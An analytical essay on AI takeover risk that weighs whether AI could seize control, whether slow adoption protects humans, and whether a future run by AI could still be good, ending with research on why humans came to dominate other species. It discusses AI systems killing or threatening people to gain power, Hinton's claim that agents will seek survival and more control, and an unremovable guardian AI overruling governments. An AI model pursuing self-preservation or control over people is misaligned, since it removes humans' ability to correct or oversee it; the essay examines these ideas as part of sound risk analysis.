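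The best reply is that taking control is a contest, where only the lead over an opponent matters, so an AI could win without being able to predict something like world GDP in 2250. Under the usual chess rating system, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%, whether both players are amateurs or both are stronger than any human. Grace accepts that returns needn't diminish in competitive tasks. Hanania discusses another reply in his response to readers' comments. He had imagined an AI gaining power through normal politics, and readers pointed out that it could instead find a way to kill everyone, or threaten to.

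An AI's lead would shrink if people had good AI on their side. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

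Both predictions now look doubtful. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which AI beat humans at predicting the fortunes of technology ventures. According to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (2026), adding a human made the predictions worse, which is evidence against the expectation that people with AI will keep up with AI alone. But the tournament was about ventures rather than elections, and the people in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues gave to charity, which isn't clearly against anyone's interests.

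AI forecasters may also be approaching a limit on how accurate forecasts can be. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander put a question about the period up to 2040 to two AI forecasting systems, which gave 7% and 8.8%. A human with an excellent forecasting record gave 5–10%. We would expect similar answers if the best humans were already close to the limit, though one question can't show that they are. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (also in Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander points out that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep results uncertain, so even a brilliant forecaster gains little. Armies that hide their plans are similarly hard for their enemies to predict.

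Mathematics needs no experiments, so fast progress there is consistent with the sceptics' reasoning. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, using the company's AI, Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) describes the claim as unverified. Days later, Zvi Mowshowitz treated the hypothesis as proved in *AI #196* (2026) and wrote that Anthropic had cut the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

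Diminishing returns remain a good reason to doubt that AI would quickly master medicine or long-range politics. They are a much weaker reason to doubt that it would do so in software, including breaking into computers, because an AI can test its ideas there in seconds.

### Institutions that can refuse

Even a very capable AI needs access to money, machines or people. Pinker thinks that without human cooperation a superintelligence would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because it couldn't build its own processors, power supply and robots. Grace notes that money, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness help in getting power, but that AI systems might have no property, wages or legal rights. People may also have good reason not to employ a system whose goals they can't check.

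Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into a general account of how technology changes society. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the innovation that turns methods into products, and the adoption of those products. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and law firms adopt the tool only when someone convinces them to. Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption can lag decades behind what the technology can do.

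Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant here. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations mostly in control and a growing share of human jobs consisting of controlling AI. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They say they don't know what comes after the world they describe.

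Their view has changed little since. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that there are so many bottlenecks between capability and impact that the big effects will take decades, not months or years. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argued that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

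The exception is large, because self-improving AI is what many pessimists worry about. Companies are also trying to build it. Axios reports that OpenAI has hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead work on it, and that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for the same purpose. An AI company that uses its own systems for research doesn't have to wait for law firms or hospitals to adopt them. However, in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list their August 2026 essay, which gives early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

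Slow adoption is also a weaker defence against an AI that acts without permission. A hospital that declines to buy a diagnostic system can still have its computers broken into. The obstacles for an AI that has to take what it needs are security and physical resources, and we can learn little about either from the history of electricity.

Outside software and AI research, recent progress has done little to weaken the argument about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expected models to improve, and their claim is about how better models go on to change the world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found it strange that a disappointing model, GPT-5, had won them supporters, since one product release is weak evidence about a process that takes decades. The same reasoning applies to an impressive release.

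A slow transition to AI can still end with humans out of control. A law firm can refuse to use AI until its competitors offer the same work at a tenth of the price, and a government can refuse until a rival's army adopts it. If each institution gives in to this kind of pressure, a transition that takes forty years instead of four gives people more time to notice and change course, but it may not change the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI is a tool we "can and should remain in control of". Their evidence about past technologies supports "can" for the next few decades. After that, whether we can remain in control depends on whether people keep refusing even when it puts them at a disadvantage.

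## The case that the future could be good without humans in control

If people stop refusing to hand over control, or an AI takes it anyway, the future could still turn out well. People give five reasons to think so. Sparing humans would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, it might gain by trading with us, it might care about us, it could protect us from other dangers, and AI systems could be worthy successors even if humans died out. Each is a reason to raise P(good if lost), though they don't all rely on the same standard of "good". The first reason is the best, because an AI would need very little goodwill to act on it. But an AI acting on it would probably leave humanity no more than a small, comfortable part of the universe.

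### What it would cost to spare us

Pessimists often say that an AI would kill us because it could use our atoms for something else. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares defends this claim for an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could burn plants and animals for energy. It could also build a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, which would freeze Earth, and nothing would stop it from doing both. The AI would also have a reason to prevent people who have built one superintelligence from building another.

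How much would it lose by leaving us alone? Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives a figure for the light. Earth catches sunlight on a disc with a radius (r) of about 6,370 km. At Earth's distance (d) of 150 million km, the Sun's light has spread over a whole sphere. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

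πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6,370 / 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that left Earth its sunlight and collected the rest of the Sun's output would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of that energy. Human bodies need far less. At 100 watts each, eight billion people run on 800 gigawatts, about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output, although growing their food wastes a lot more.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares with a guess about the AI's whole future. He thinks it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. The main cost of sparing us would be delay, because building industry at top speed would wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable might slow the AI down by about a month. Waiting costs something because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Suppose, for illustration, that the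 resources within reach shrink evenly to nothing over 10 billion years. Then a month's delay costs

1 / (12 × 10,000,000,000) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²

or about eight trillionths of everything.

Christiano points out that people would pay far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, for many things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well. If an AI's preferences were similarly messy, a slight preference for our survival would be enough for it to keep us alive.

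Yudkowsky objects that an AI wouldn't spare us just because doing so would take only a tiny share of its resources. The businessman Bernard Arnault had $170 billion, and $77 is the same fraction of that as Earth's share of the Sun's light. He won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. That's correct, but Christiano doesn't claim that an AI with no concern for us would spare us. They disagree about whether it would have any. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, and go on caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. How likely training is to produce such concern is a separate question. But because sparing us would take so little, it isn't enough for pessimists to argue that an AI would care much more about other things than about us. They have to argue that it would give us less than about a billionth of the weight, or that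 it would have some positive reason to get rid of us.

Fear of a rival superintelligence is one such reason, but probably a weak one for an AI that has already taken control. Another commenter on Soares's post noted that such an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human, since running them would take few resources compared with feeding the human.

More troublingly, Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved version. He compares this with people who set out to preserve the natural world and then alter it so that wild animals no longer suffer. If an AI treated us like that, there might be plenty of happy human-like creatures and no humans. The AI might care about our happiness, our DNA or our stories without caring about what we want. If it did care about what we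 want, it could ask us, and nearly all of us would say we didn't want to be replaced.

Slight concern for humans might also fail to protect them in a war between AI systems. Seizing what humans need might give one system a lead of a few days, which would hardly matter to AI systems as a whole but could decide which of them wins. A relatively weak AI might also kill people because it had no gentler way to control them. Christiano considered these more likely causes of death than indifference, and because of them he thought a takeover was about as likely as not to kill billions.

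If an AI's slight concern for humans is enough to protect them, people now alive could have good lives. The outcome would still be much worse by human values, because humanity would keep one planet and the AI would decide what happens everywhere else. Soares cares mostly about everywhere else, so he hasn't thought much about whether we would end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. One commenter told him that most people care much more about whether they and their families get killed.

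### Why don't we trade with ants?

Katja Grace (2023) disputes a common objection to the hope that AI would trade with us, which is that humans don't trade with ants. She thinks the objection wrongly implies that ants have nothing to offer, when they could clean pipes, dig tunnels, chase other insects off crops and spy on people.

She estimates what it would cost to have ants clean a cafeteria floor. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5 kg animal in perhaps three weeks, so it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses this is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants could therefore sweep the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

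Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't talk to them. We can't explain the job or promise payment, and an ant may be unable to remember a deal for five minutes. Both sides would benefit even from a deal in which the ants leave the house and we don't poison them. AI can talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't stop it from trading with us.

This is a good answer to the slogan, but not very reassuring about AI. Talking ants would be worth hiring because they can do things we can't. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, and that we would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She hopes this comes some time after AI becomes powerful, which would leave us with niche jobs for a while.

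Two species can also benefit each other without agreement, which biologists call mutualism. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, and catch rodents more easily there. People protect honeybees because they pollinate crops. The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, thinks humans already do something similar for AI by building its data centres, mining its rare earths and neglecting their families to improve it, all for little in return. He also expects AI to prefer the cold vacuum of space to a wet planet, so it would have little reason to compete with us for Earth.

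Humans might also be useful as a backup for civilisation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) that Elon Musk sees us this way, even if we end up as something like a tribe of chimpanzees. He argues that nobody has yet shown digital superintelligence to be reliable, while humans have a long record of surviving on Earth.

All these services are valuable only until the AI finds a better supplier. Stock himself describes how an AI could wait a century while people trained robots to do everything humans do, and then get rid of us.

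Economists have a more general argument for trade, called comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45. In the same way, a superintelligence could gain by trading with people who are worse than it is at every task.

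But the calculation takes for granted that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their land. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person does work worth $10 a day to an AI and lives on land and sunlight that its machines could use to produce $1,000 a day. The AI would do better to take the land. Yudkowsky's example is horses, which were as strong as ever after the car arrived, but whose work no longer always paid for their hay. Trade alone protects people only as long as

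value of their work to the AI > value of what the AI could make with the resources they live on

or as long as taking those resources would cost the AI more than it gained. Trade could therefore give people now alive decent lives for some time, but their grandchildren might have nothing to sell.

### An AI that cares about us

Soares notes that many of the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them around. Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make modern AI possible, hopes AI would feel something much stronger for us. He told a conference in August 2025 that smart AI agents would soon acquire two subgoals: staying alive and getting more control (Futurism, *Mommy Issues*). He doesn't expect humans to keep such systems submissive. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is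 "a mother being controlled by her baby".

Hinton would like developers to give AI an instinct towards humans like a mother's towards her baby. A baby can't outwit or overpower its mother, but it gets its way by crying, because she finds the crying hard to bear and wants the baby to thrive. Hinton argues that most AIs with this instinct would keep it even if they could rewrite themselves, because they wouldn't want us to die. Instrumental convergence would help us here, since keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it.

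This only helps once the AI has the right goal. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton said he didn't know how to create maternal instincts in AI technically. Natural selection produced them in mammals because mothers who looked after their young left more descendants. Nothing similar ties an AI's success to human babies, so developers would have to supply the instinct on purpose.

The comparison also makes a baby sound more powerful than it is. A baby influences when its mother sleeps, but she decides where they live, and she takes the scissors away even if it screams. Hinton's proposal therefore aims to make losing control go well rather than to prevent it. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him saying that we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". However, we would also be unable to fire a bad AI mother.

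A good AI mother would take excellent care of the people now alive. Whether the future would be good by human values depends on whether the AI let humanity become independent. Most human parents want this for their children, but an AI whose strongest wish was to keep us from dying might never allow it.

Musk also expects humans to lose control, but he hopes AI's curiosity will lead it to preserve us. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), the transcript of a July interview with The Economist, he says that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years, and that he finds humans controlling AI as hard to imagine as chimpanzees controlling us. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because we are more interesting than rocks. In his view, eliminating us would gain it a tiny number of extra robots and lose it everything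 it could have learned from us. Curiosity would then be the slight preference that is enough to save us, since, as in the earlier argument, sparing us would take few resources.

Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe, but they aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could have exterminated the chimpanzees but had made protected zones for them instead. *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, describes a later interview in which he suggested that AI might have as little interest in ruling us as we have in interfering with chimpanzees in a forest. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him once warning that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed those primates into a very small habitat. He is right about both the protected zones and the lost habitat. Chimpanzees need the zones because people have taken so much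 of their habitat, and they are still endangered.

Patel also asked why an AI would find humans more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk replied that an AI would learn very little from a few more identical robots. But as Patel pointed out, the AI could make a million different kinds of robot.

A bigger problem is that a curious AI might not be kind. Medical researchers find mice extremely interesting, and they give them cancer in order to study them. A curious AI might keep a few thousand humans as specimens, or start a famine to see what happens. Musk admits that he is talking about probabilities, and he wants AI to have good values as well. His picture of a good outcome is Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which hugely superior machines run a society of free and pampered people. But those machines are fond of people, and curiosity alone wouldn't make an AI fond of us.

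### A guard against other dangers

Humans who keep control may still destroy themselves with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or something nobody has invented yet. An AI in charge of the world could prevent this if it wanted to. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes risks that grow the longer we stay in a dangerous situation from risks that come with a single transition. Nuclear war is a risk of the first kind, and creating a superintelligence is mostly a risk of the second.

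Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 0.2% chance of destroying itself in each year that it stays in control. Its chance of surviving for a given number of years is then

0.998^(number of years)

which is 82% after a century and 37% after five centuries. Now suppose that an AI takes control, with a 50% chance that it kills everyone immediately and a 50% chance that it guards us so well that we face almost no further risk. Humanity's chance of survival is 50% however long we wait. The takeover looks terrible over one century and better than human control after about 350 years. So the argument is weakest by the standard of what is good for people now alive, most of whom will be dead in a century anyway. It's stronger for someone who cares mainly about the distant future.

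The obvious objection is that humans have a third choice, which is to reduce the yearly risk themselves, perhaps with AI that detects new diseases or verifies arms treaties and leaves people in charge. If they halved the risk to 0.1%, their chance of surviving five centuries would rise from 37% to about 61%, and the AI guardian would no longer look like the better bet. Nielsen's worry about the power that superintelligence confers is a partial reply, because a tyrant couldn't use a guardian that no human controls.

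A guardian AI would be impossible to remove from power. To stop every dangerous laboratory and every war, it would have to overrule any government, and go on doing so indefinitely. If its idea of safety included banning mountaineering or scientific research, nobody could correct it. A good guardian would be hard to recognise at first, because an AI that didn't care about us would also have reason to take away our weapons and stop us from building a rival.

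An AI guardian that prevented disasters and otherwise left people alone could be good both by the standard of human values and for people now alive. People would run almost everything, but only because the AI let them, much as humans let gorillas choose where to sleep.

### Worthy successors

Some people think the future could be good even without humans in it. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our descendants. He expected them to work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while we faded away like aged parents. Parents don't usually think it's a tragedy that their children will outlive them and disagree with them. Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that we should prepare to hand over to AI instead of resisting it. Musk holds a milder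 version of this view. He told Patel that it would be good for intelligence to spread through the universe, ideally with humans included, even if they made up less than 1% of that intelligence.

It is hard to say which machines would deserve this welcome. If value depends on consciousness, machines that feel nothing wouldn't deserve it, even if they proved beautiful theorems. If value depends on achievement or variety, a galaxy of identical paperclip factories wouldn't qualify, however clever the factories were. Pessimists add that the wish for a universe full of varied and happy minds is a human value, so an AI that didn't inherit it would have no reason to create such a universe.

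Defenders of succession can reply that the paperclip example is unfair because it uses a goal that seems silly and empty to us. Real AI systems might have goals as complicated as ours, and ours would probably look just as strange to them. Defenders also argue that if we were the created minds, we wouldn't think our makers were entitled to keep us as servants forever just because their tastes differed from ours. This is a good reason to treat AI systems decently, but a much weaker reason to hand them everything, since refusing to enslave someone doesn't require giving them what you own.

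Christiano took a cautious position between these views in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He separated two ways a future that belongs to AI could be good. The AI systems might want what we want, or they might flourish on their own terms and give us reason to be glad for them. He spent most of his time on the first and treated the second as a possible backup plan. He guessed that the backup would recover about 25% of the expected value we would lose by building unaligned AI, though he said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. The figure is a share of expected value rather than the chance of a good future, since a guaranteed outcome a quarter as valuable as the best would also give 25%. Christiano also warned against relying on sympathy, since people will sympathise with a machine that seems appealing whether or not there is anything inside it to sympathise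 with.

A worthy successor would meet the broadest standard, and perhaps partly the standard of human values, but the outcome would still be bad for people alive today if it killed them. Someone can welcome intelligent descendants and still object to being murdered by them, and the objection is stronger because sparing humans would take so few resources. If an AI could let us live by giving up a billionth of its resources, and killed us anyway when no war compelled it to, it would probably care little about other minds, which is a good reason to doubt that it was a worthy successor.

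## What made humans dominant over other species

The comparison with gorillas is relevant to AI only if humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. Anthropologists and psychologists were arguing about the cause of human dominance long before it came up in the debate about AI. Some credit individual reasoning ability. Others credit the knowledge that groups build up over many generations, or people's ability to cooperate in very large numbers. The evidence supports a mixture of these explanations. No other animal's brain would have been enough, but humans had their brains for a very long time before they had much power.

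### Brains, culture and cooperation

The argument that intelligence made humans dominant starts with how animals get food. Almost everything they eat, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that benefits from keeping it. Prey therefore evolve speed, armour or poison, and predators evolve ways round these defences over many generations. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, argues that humans get round them within a lifetime by working out causes and effects. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore named this way of life the cognitive niche in 1987.

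Humans can invent a new technique during a single hunt, too quickly for their prey to evolve a defence. Pinker's best example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else, fan smoke into it, and block the other exits where smoke comes out. Once, after several failed attempts to dig down to the animal, a hunter tied a knot in a vine and twirled it along the burrow while his companions listened for it through the ground. They dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo.

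The rival explanation is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that grows as each generation learns from the last and adds to it. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but they don't think anyone is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. For example, to get through an Arctic winter, the Central Inuit used caribou skins from the autumn hunt, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They burned seal fat in stone lamps and lashed sinew to the backs of their bows because they had no good wood for long ones.

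Another explanation for human dominance is that so many humans can work together. Chimpanzees cooperate in groups of a few dozen that know each other, while an army or a company can coordinate thousands of strangers. Cooperation may also have helped produce our intelligence. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, people came to depend on each other for food and on culture for skills, and natural selection then favoured people who were good at solving problems together.

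In their purest forms, these explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | A clever person in an unfamiliar place | A small group cut off from others | When humans become powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual brainpower | Works out how to live there | Keeps useful tools or reinvents them | Soon after the modern brain appears |
| Cumulative culture | Fails without local teachers | Loses difficult skills | After knowledge has built up for a long time |
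| Large-scale cooperation | Achieves little alone | Can't carry out large projects | When large societies form |

Hardly anyone holds such a pure view. Pinker himself thinks that know-how, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable. He disagrees with Boyd and colleagues about how much individual reasoning contributed to human dominance.

### Lost explorers and lost tools

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, with a carefully chosen crew, food for three years and an extensive library. The ice trapped them at King William Island. All 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where, as Boyd notes in *Culture*, the Inuit had been raising children for at least 700 years. The sailors had the same kind of brain as the Inuit, but they failed to work out how to survive there in about two years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters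 on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He learned from the local Netsilik people how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Franklin's men, because the Inuit lived there in small groups, and 129 people arriving together would have struggled to feed themselves even with the right skills. But the case is good evidence that intelligence doesn't quickly replace local knowledge. It also suggests that intelligence helps people learn existing methods quickly, since Amundsen needed only two winters to learn what had taken centuries to develop.

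Whole populations can lose knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more experienced Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. Afterwards the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They remembered that these things existed but couldn't make them. They went without for about 40 years, although there were caribou to hunt and plenty of fish in the streams, until migrants from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and taught them how to make the tools again. Boyd and colleagues report that the Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately and that their shrinking population began to grow, so the tools were clearly useful.

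Tasmania is the most famous example and a much more doubtful one. Rising seas cut it off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, with far simpler tools than the Aboriginal people of the mainland. In 2004 Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had been too small to keep its skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few lucky ones are better, and a larger population has more lucky ones:

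change in skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. Skill improves only if N is large enough to make the total positive. If α is five times β, as it might be for a simple skill, about 84 people are enough. If α is nine times β, about 4,600 people are needed. A skill that difficult would slowly decay in Tasmania but keep improving on the mainland.

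The model works, but it may not describe what happened. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their environment, so the Tasmanians may have had few tools because they needed few. They stopped eating fish about 4,000 years ago, which looks like a loss unless seals and shellfish gave them more food for the same effort. Some mainland tools may have come into use only after the sea rose, in which case the Tasmanians never had them. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more generally that population size doesn't explain past changes in technology.

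Data from other islands only partly support Henrich's model. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfishing tools of ten island societies in Oceania. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, as the model predicts. Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds, while Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had fewer kinds than Tikopia, with 1,500, and ten islands are a very small sample. The Polar Inuit are better evidence that isolated people can lose useful knowledge, and Tasmania adds little to that evidence.

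### Children, apes and a puzzle box

If humans dominate because they are generally more intelligent, young children should beat apes at most kinds of mental test, but if the reason is culture, they should be ahead mainly in the skills needed to learn from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but hadn't started school.

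The physical tasks included following a reward as an experimenter moved it between cups, judging which of two amounts was larger, and fetching food with a stick. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, understanding a gesture that showed where food was, and working out what someone was trying to do. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes 33–36%.

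Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans start out with unusual skills for learning from other people and acquire most of their other advantages through them. That's plausible, but the tests have two weaknesses. A human gave all the demonstrations and gestures, which probably made the social tasks easier for the children. The tests may also be too crude to detect a difference in general intelligence between chimpanzees and children, because they barely distinguish chimpanzees from macaques. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012), Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and five baboons, which did about as well as the apes. The chimpanzees beat the macaques only at tasks about space and tool use.

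To test whether knowledge builds up within a group, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave a puzzle box to groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The box had three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of the 33 chimpanzees had solved the final stage, and no capuchin ever did. In most of the groups of children, at least two children solved it within two and a half hours. The children copied and taught each other and shared their rewards, while the chimpanzees and capuchins did little or none of this.

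Dean and colleagues hadn't checked whether a child could solve the box alone, so their result was weaker evidence for culture than it seemed. Reindl, Gwilliams, Dean and colleagues later ran that test in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* and found that children can reach the last stage without help. So the children in the first experiment may have done better partly because each child was better at solving puzzles.

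Chimpanzees have also turned out to be better social learners than the experiment suggested. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), researchers left a puzzle box with two groups of chimpanzees for three months, and none of the 66 animals solved it. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the solution. But chimpanzees don't readily give up a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, most chimpanzees that knew a laborious way to get food kept using it after watching another chimpanzee use a faster one. They switched only when the old way became much worse.

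When an adult opens a puzzle box and includes some pointless steps, children copy those steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them and get the reward faster. This makes the children look less intelligent, but blind copying helps when nobody can see what a step is for. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by soaking and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that harmful amounts of cyanide can be too small to taste. Someone who noticed that a shorter method tastes just as good, and switched to it, would slowly poison their family.

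But copying can't be the whole explanation either. If people only ever copied, nobody would discover anything, and their methods would go out of date as conditions changed. Boyd and colleagues point out that imitation helps a population only if it also makes people better at producing useful knowledge. It can do this if, for instance, people copy where learning is hard and experiment where it's easy, which takes judgement. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) asked chains of people to build baskets for carrying rice. The baskets improved along the chain even when people could only examine earlier baskets and couldn't be taught by the makers or imitate them. Intelligent people can apparently build on what they find even if nobody explains it to them.

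### A long time with the brain and without the power

The oldest fossils that many researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* come from Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. These early humans already had brains about as large as ours. If a large brain were enough to make a species dominant, humans should have become dominant soon afterwards.

Humans left Africa in their main expansion only 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. According to Boyd and colleagues, humans had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and almost the southern tip of South America by 13,000. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, adds that until recently human artefacts weren't obviously more complex than those of animals with little intelligence and no culture.

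Weight gives a rough idea of how late the change came. When farming began, about 12,000 years ago, there were perhaps five million people. At 50 kg each, about 15% of it carbon, they contained

5,000,000 × 50 kg × 0.15 ≈ 38,000 tonnes of carbon

Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that wild land mammals contained about 20 million tonnes of carbon before the great extinctions of large animals, which humans helped cause. Even if most of that was gone by the time farming began, humans made up less than 1% of the total mass of land mammals. Today humans contain about 60 million tonnes of carbon, their livestock about 100 million, and all wild mammals, including whales, about 7 million. Humans and their livestock therefore make up about 96% of all mammals by weight.

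A species' total weight doesn't measure its power. Cattle together outweigh humans, but people control them, and there are so many of them because people decided to feed them. Nearly all of the growth in human numbers over our species' 300,000 years came in roughly the last 12,500.

The brainpower explanation can be partly defended. The brain's shape kept changing until perhaps 35,000 years ago, so people may have developed fully modern minds long after they developed large brains. Hunters were also dangerous to large animals long before anyone farmed. But humans were still rare when farming began. Their population has since grown about 1,600-fold, and no change in the brain can plausibly account for that. The climate became more stable, people settled and stored food, and knowledge and organisation built up.

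The delay is good evidence that a human brain isn't sufficient for dominance, but such a brain may still be necessary. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have been surrounded by human culture, and none has acquired more than a little of it.

### Why chimpanzees don't rule mice

If intelligence brings dominance, it should do so among other animals too. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees have never controlled what happens to mice, despite being much more intelligent. AI Impacts make the same objection with elephants and moths, and Grace made a similar one with elephants and gnats. One could add ravens, which don't dominate other species either, even though *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found what its title says.

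These examples refute the general rule that a more intelligent species controls a less intelligent one. Human dominance could still be due to intelligence, which might make little difference to power until it passes a threshold. In the same way, heat makes water boil, though heating it from 20°C to 90°C isn't enough.

Cumulative culture would produce such a threshold. Suppose that each generation keeps a certain share of what the last one knew and discovers new things in proportion to what it already knows. Then

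knowledge in the next generation = (share kept + share added) × knowledge now

A species that keeps 90% of its knowledge each generation and adds 5% ends up with 5% less, so its discoveries are gradually lost. A species that keeps 96% and adds 5% gains 1% each generation. After 20 generations it knows only 22% more, which an observer might miss, but after 500 generations, or about 12,500 years, it knows 145 times as much. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small difference between two species' minds could lead to an enormous difference in power, and why that difference might take a very long time to appear.

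Some research supports the general idea. Lewis and Laland (2012) argue in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* that accurate copying matters most to cumulative culture. In the simulations in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, populations that know too little never develop reliable social learning, because their members have nothing dependable to copy. On this account, chimpanzees and mice are both below the threshold, which is why chimpanzees don't rule mice.

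The idea of a threshold helps defend the premise about humans but weakens the argument about AI. Because humans have already passed this threshold, an AI that also passed it would not automatically dominate us as we dominate gorillas. It might be much cleverer than us without being in charge, like a chimpanzee among mice. To argue from human dominance to AI dominance, pessimists need either another threshold above the human level or some reason to think that an AI's knowledge would grow much faster than ours.

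The formula suggests that faster growth could be enough. If an AI's knowledge grew by 10% in each round of learning and ours by 1%, then after 50 rounds the AI would know 117 times as much as it did at the start, and we would know 1.6 times as much. Its rounds could also be much shorter than a human generation. But this gap opens only if we don't learn what the AI learns. Gorillas can't read our books, but people can use an AI's discoveries if they can get them and understand them, so the size of the gap depends greatly on whether AI systems share their knowledge with us.

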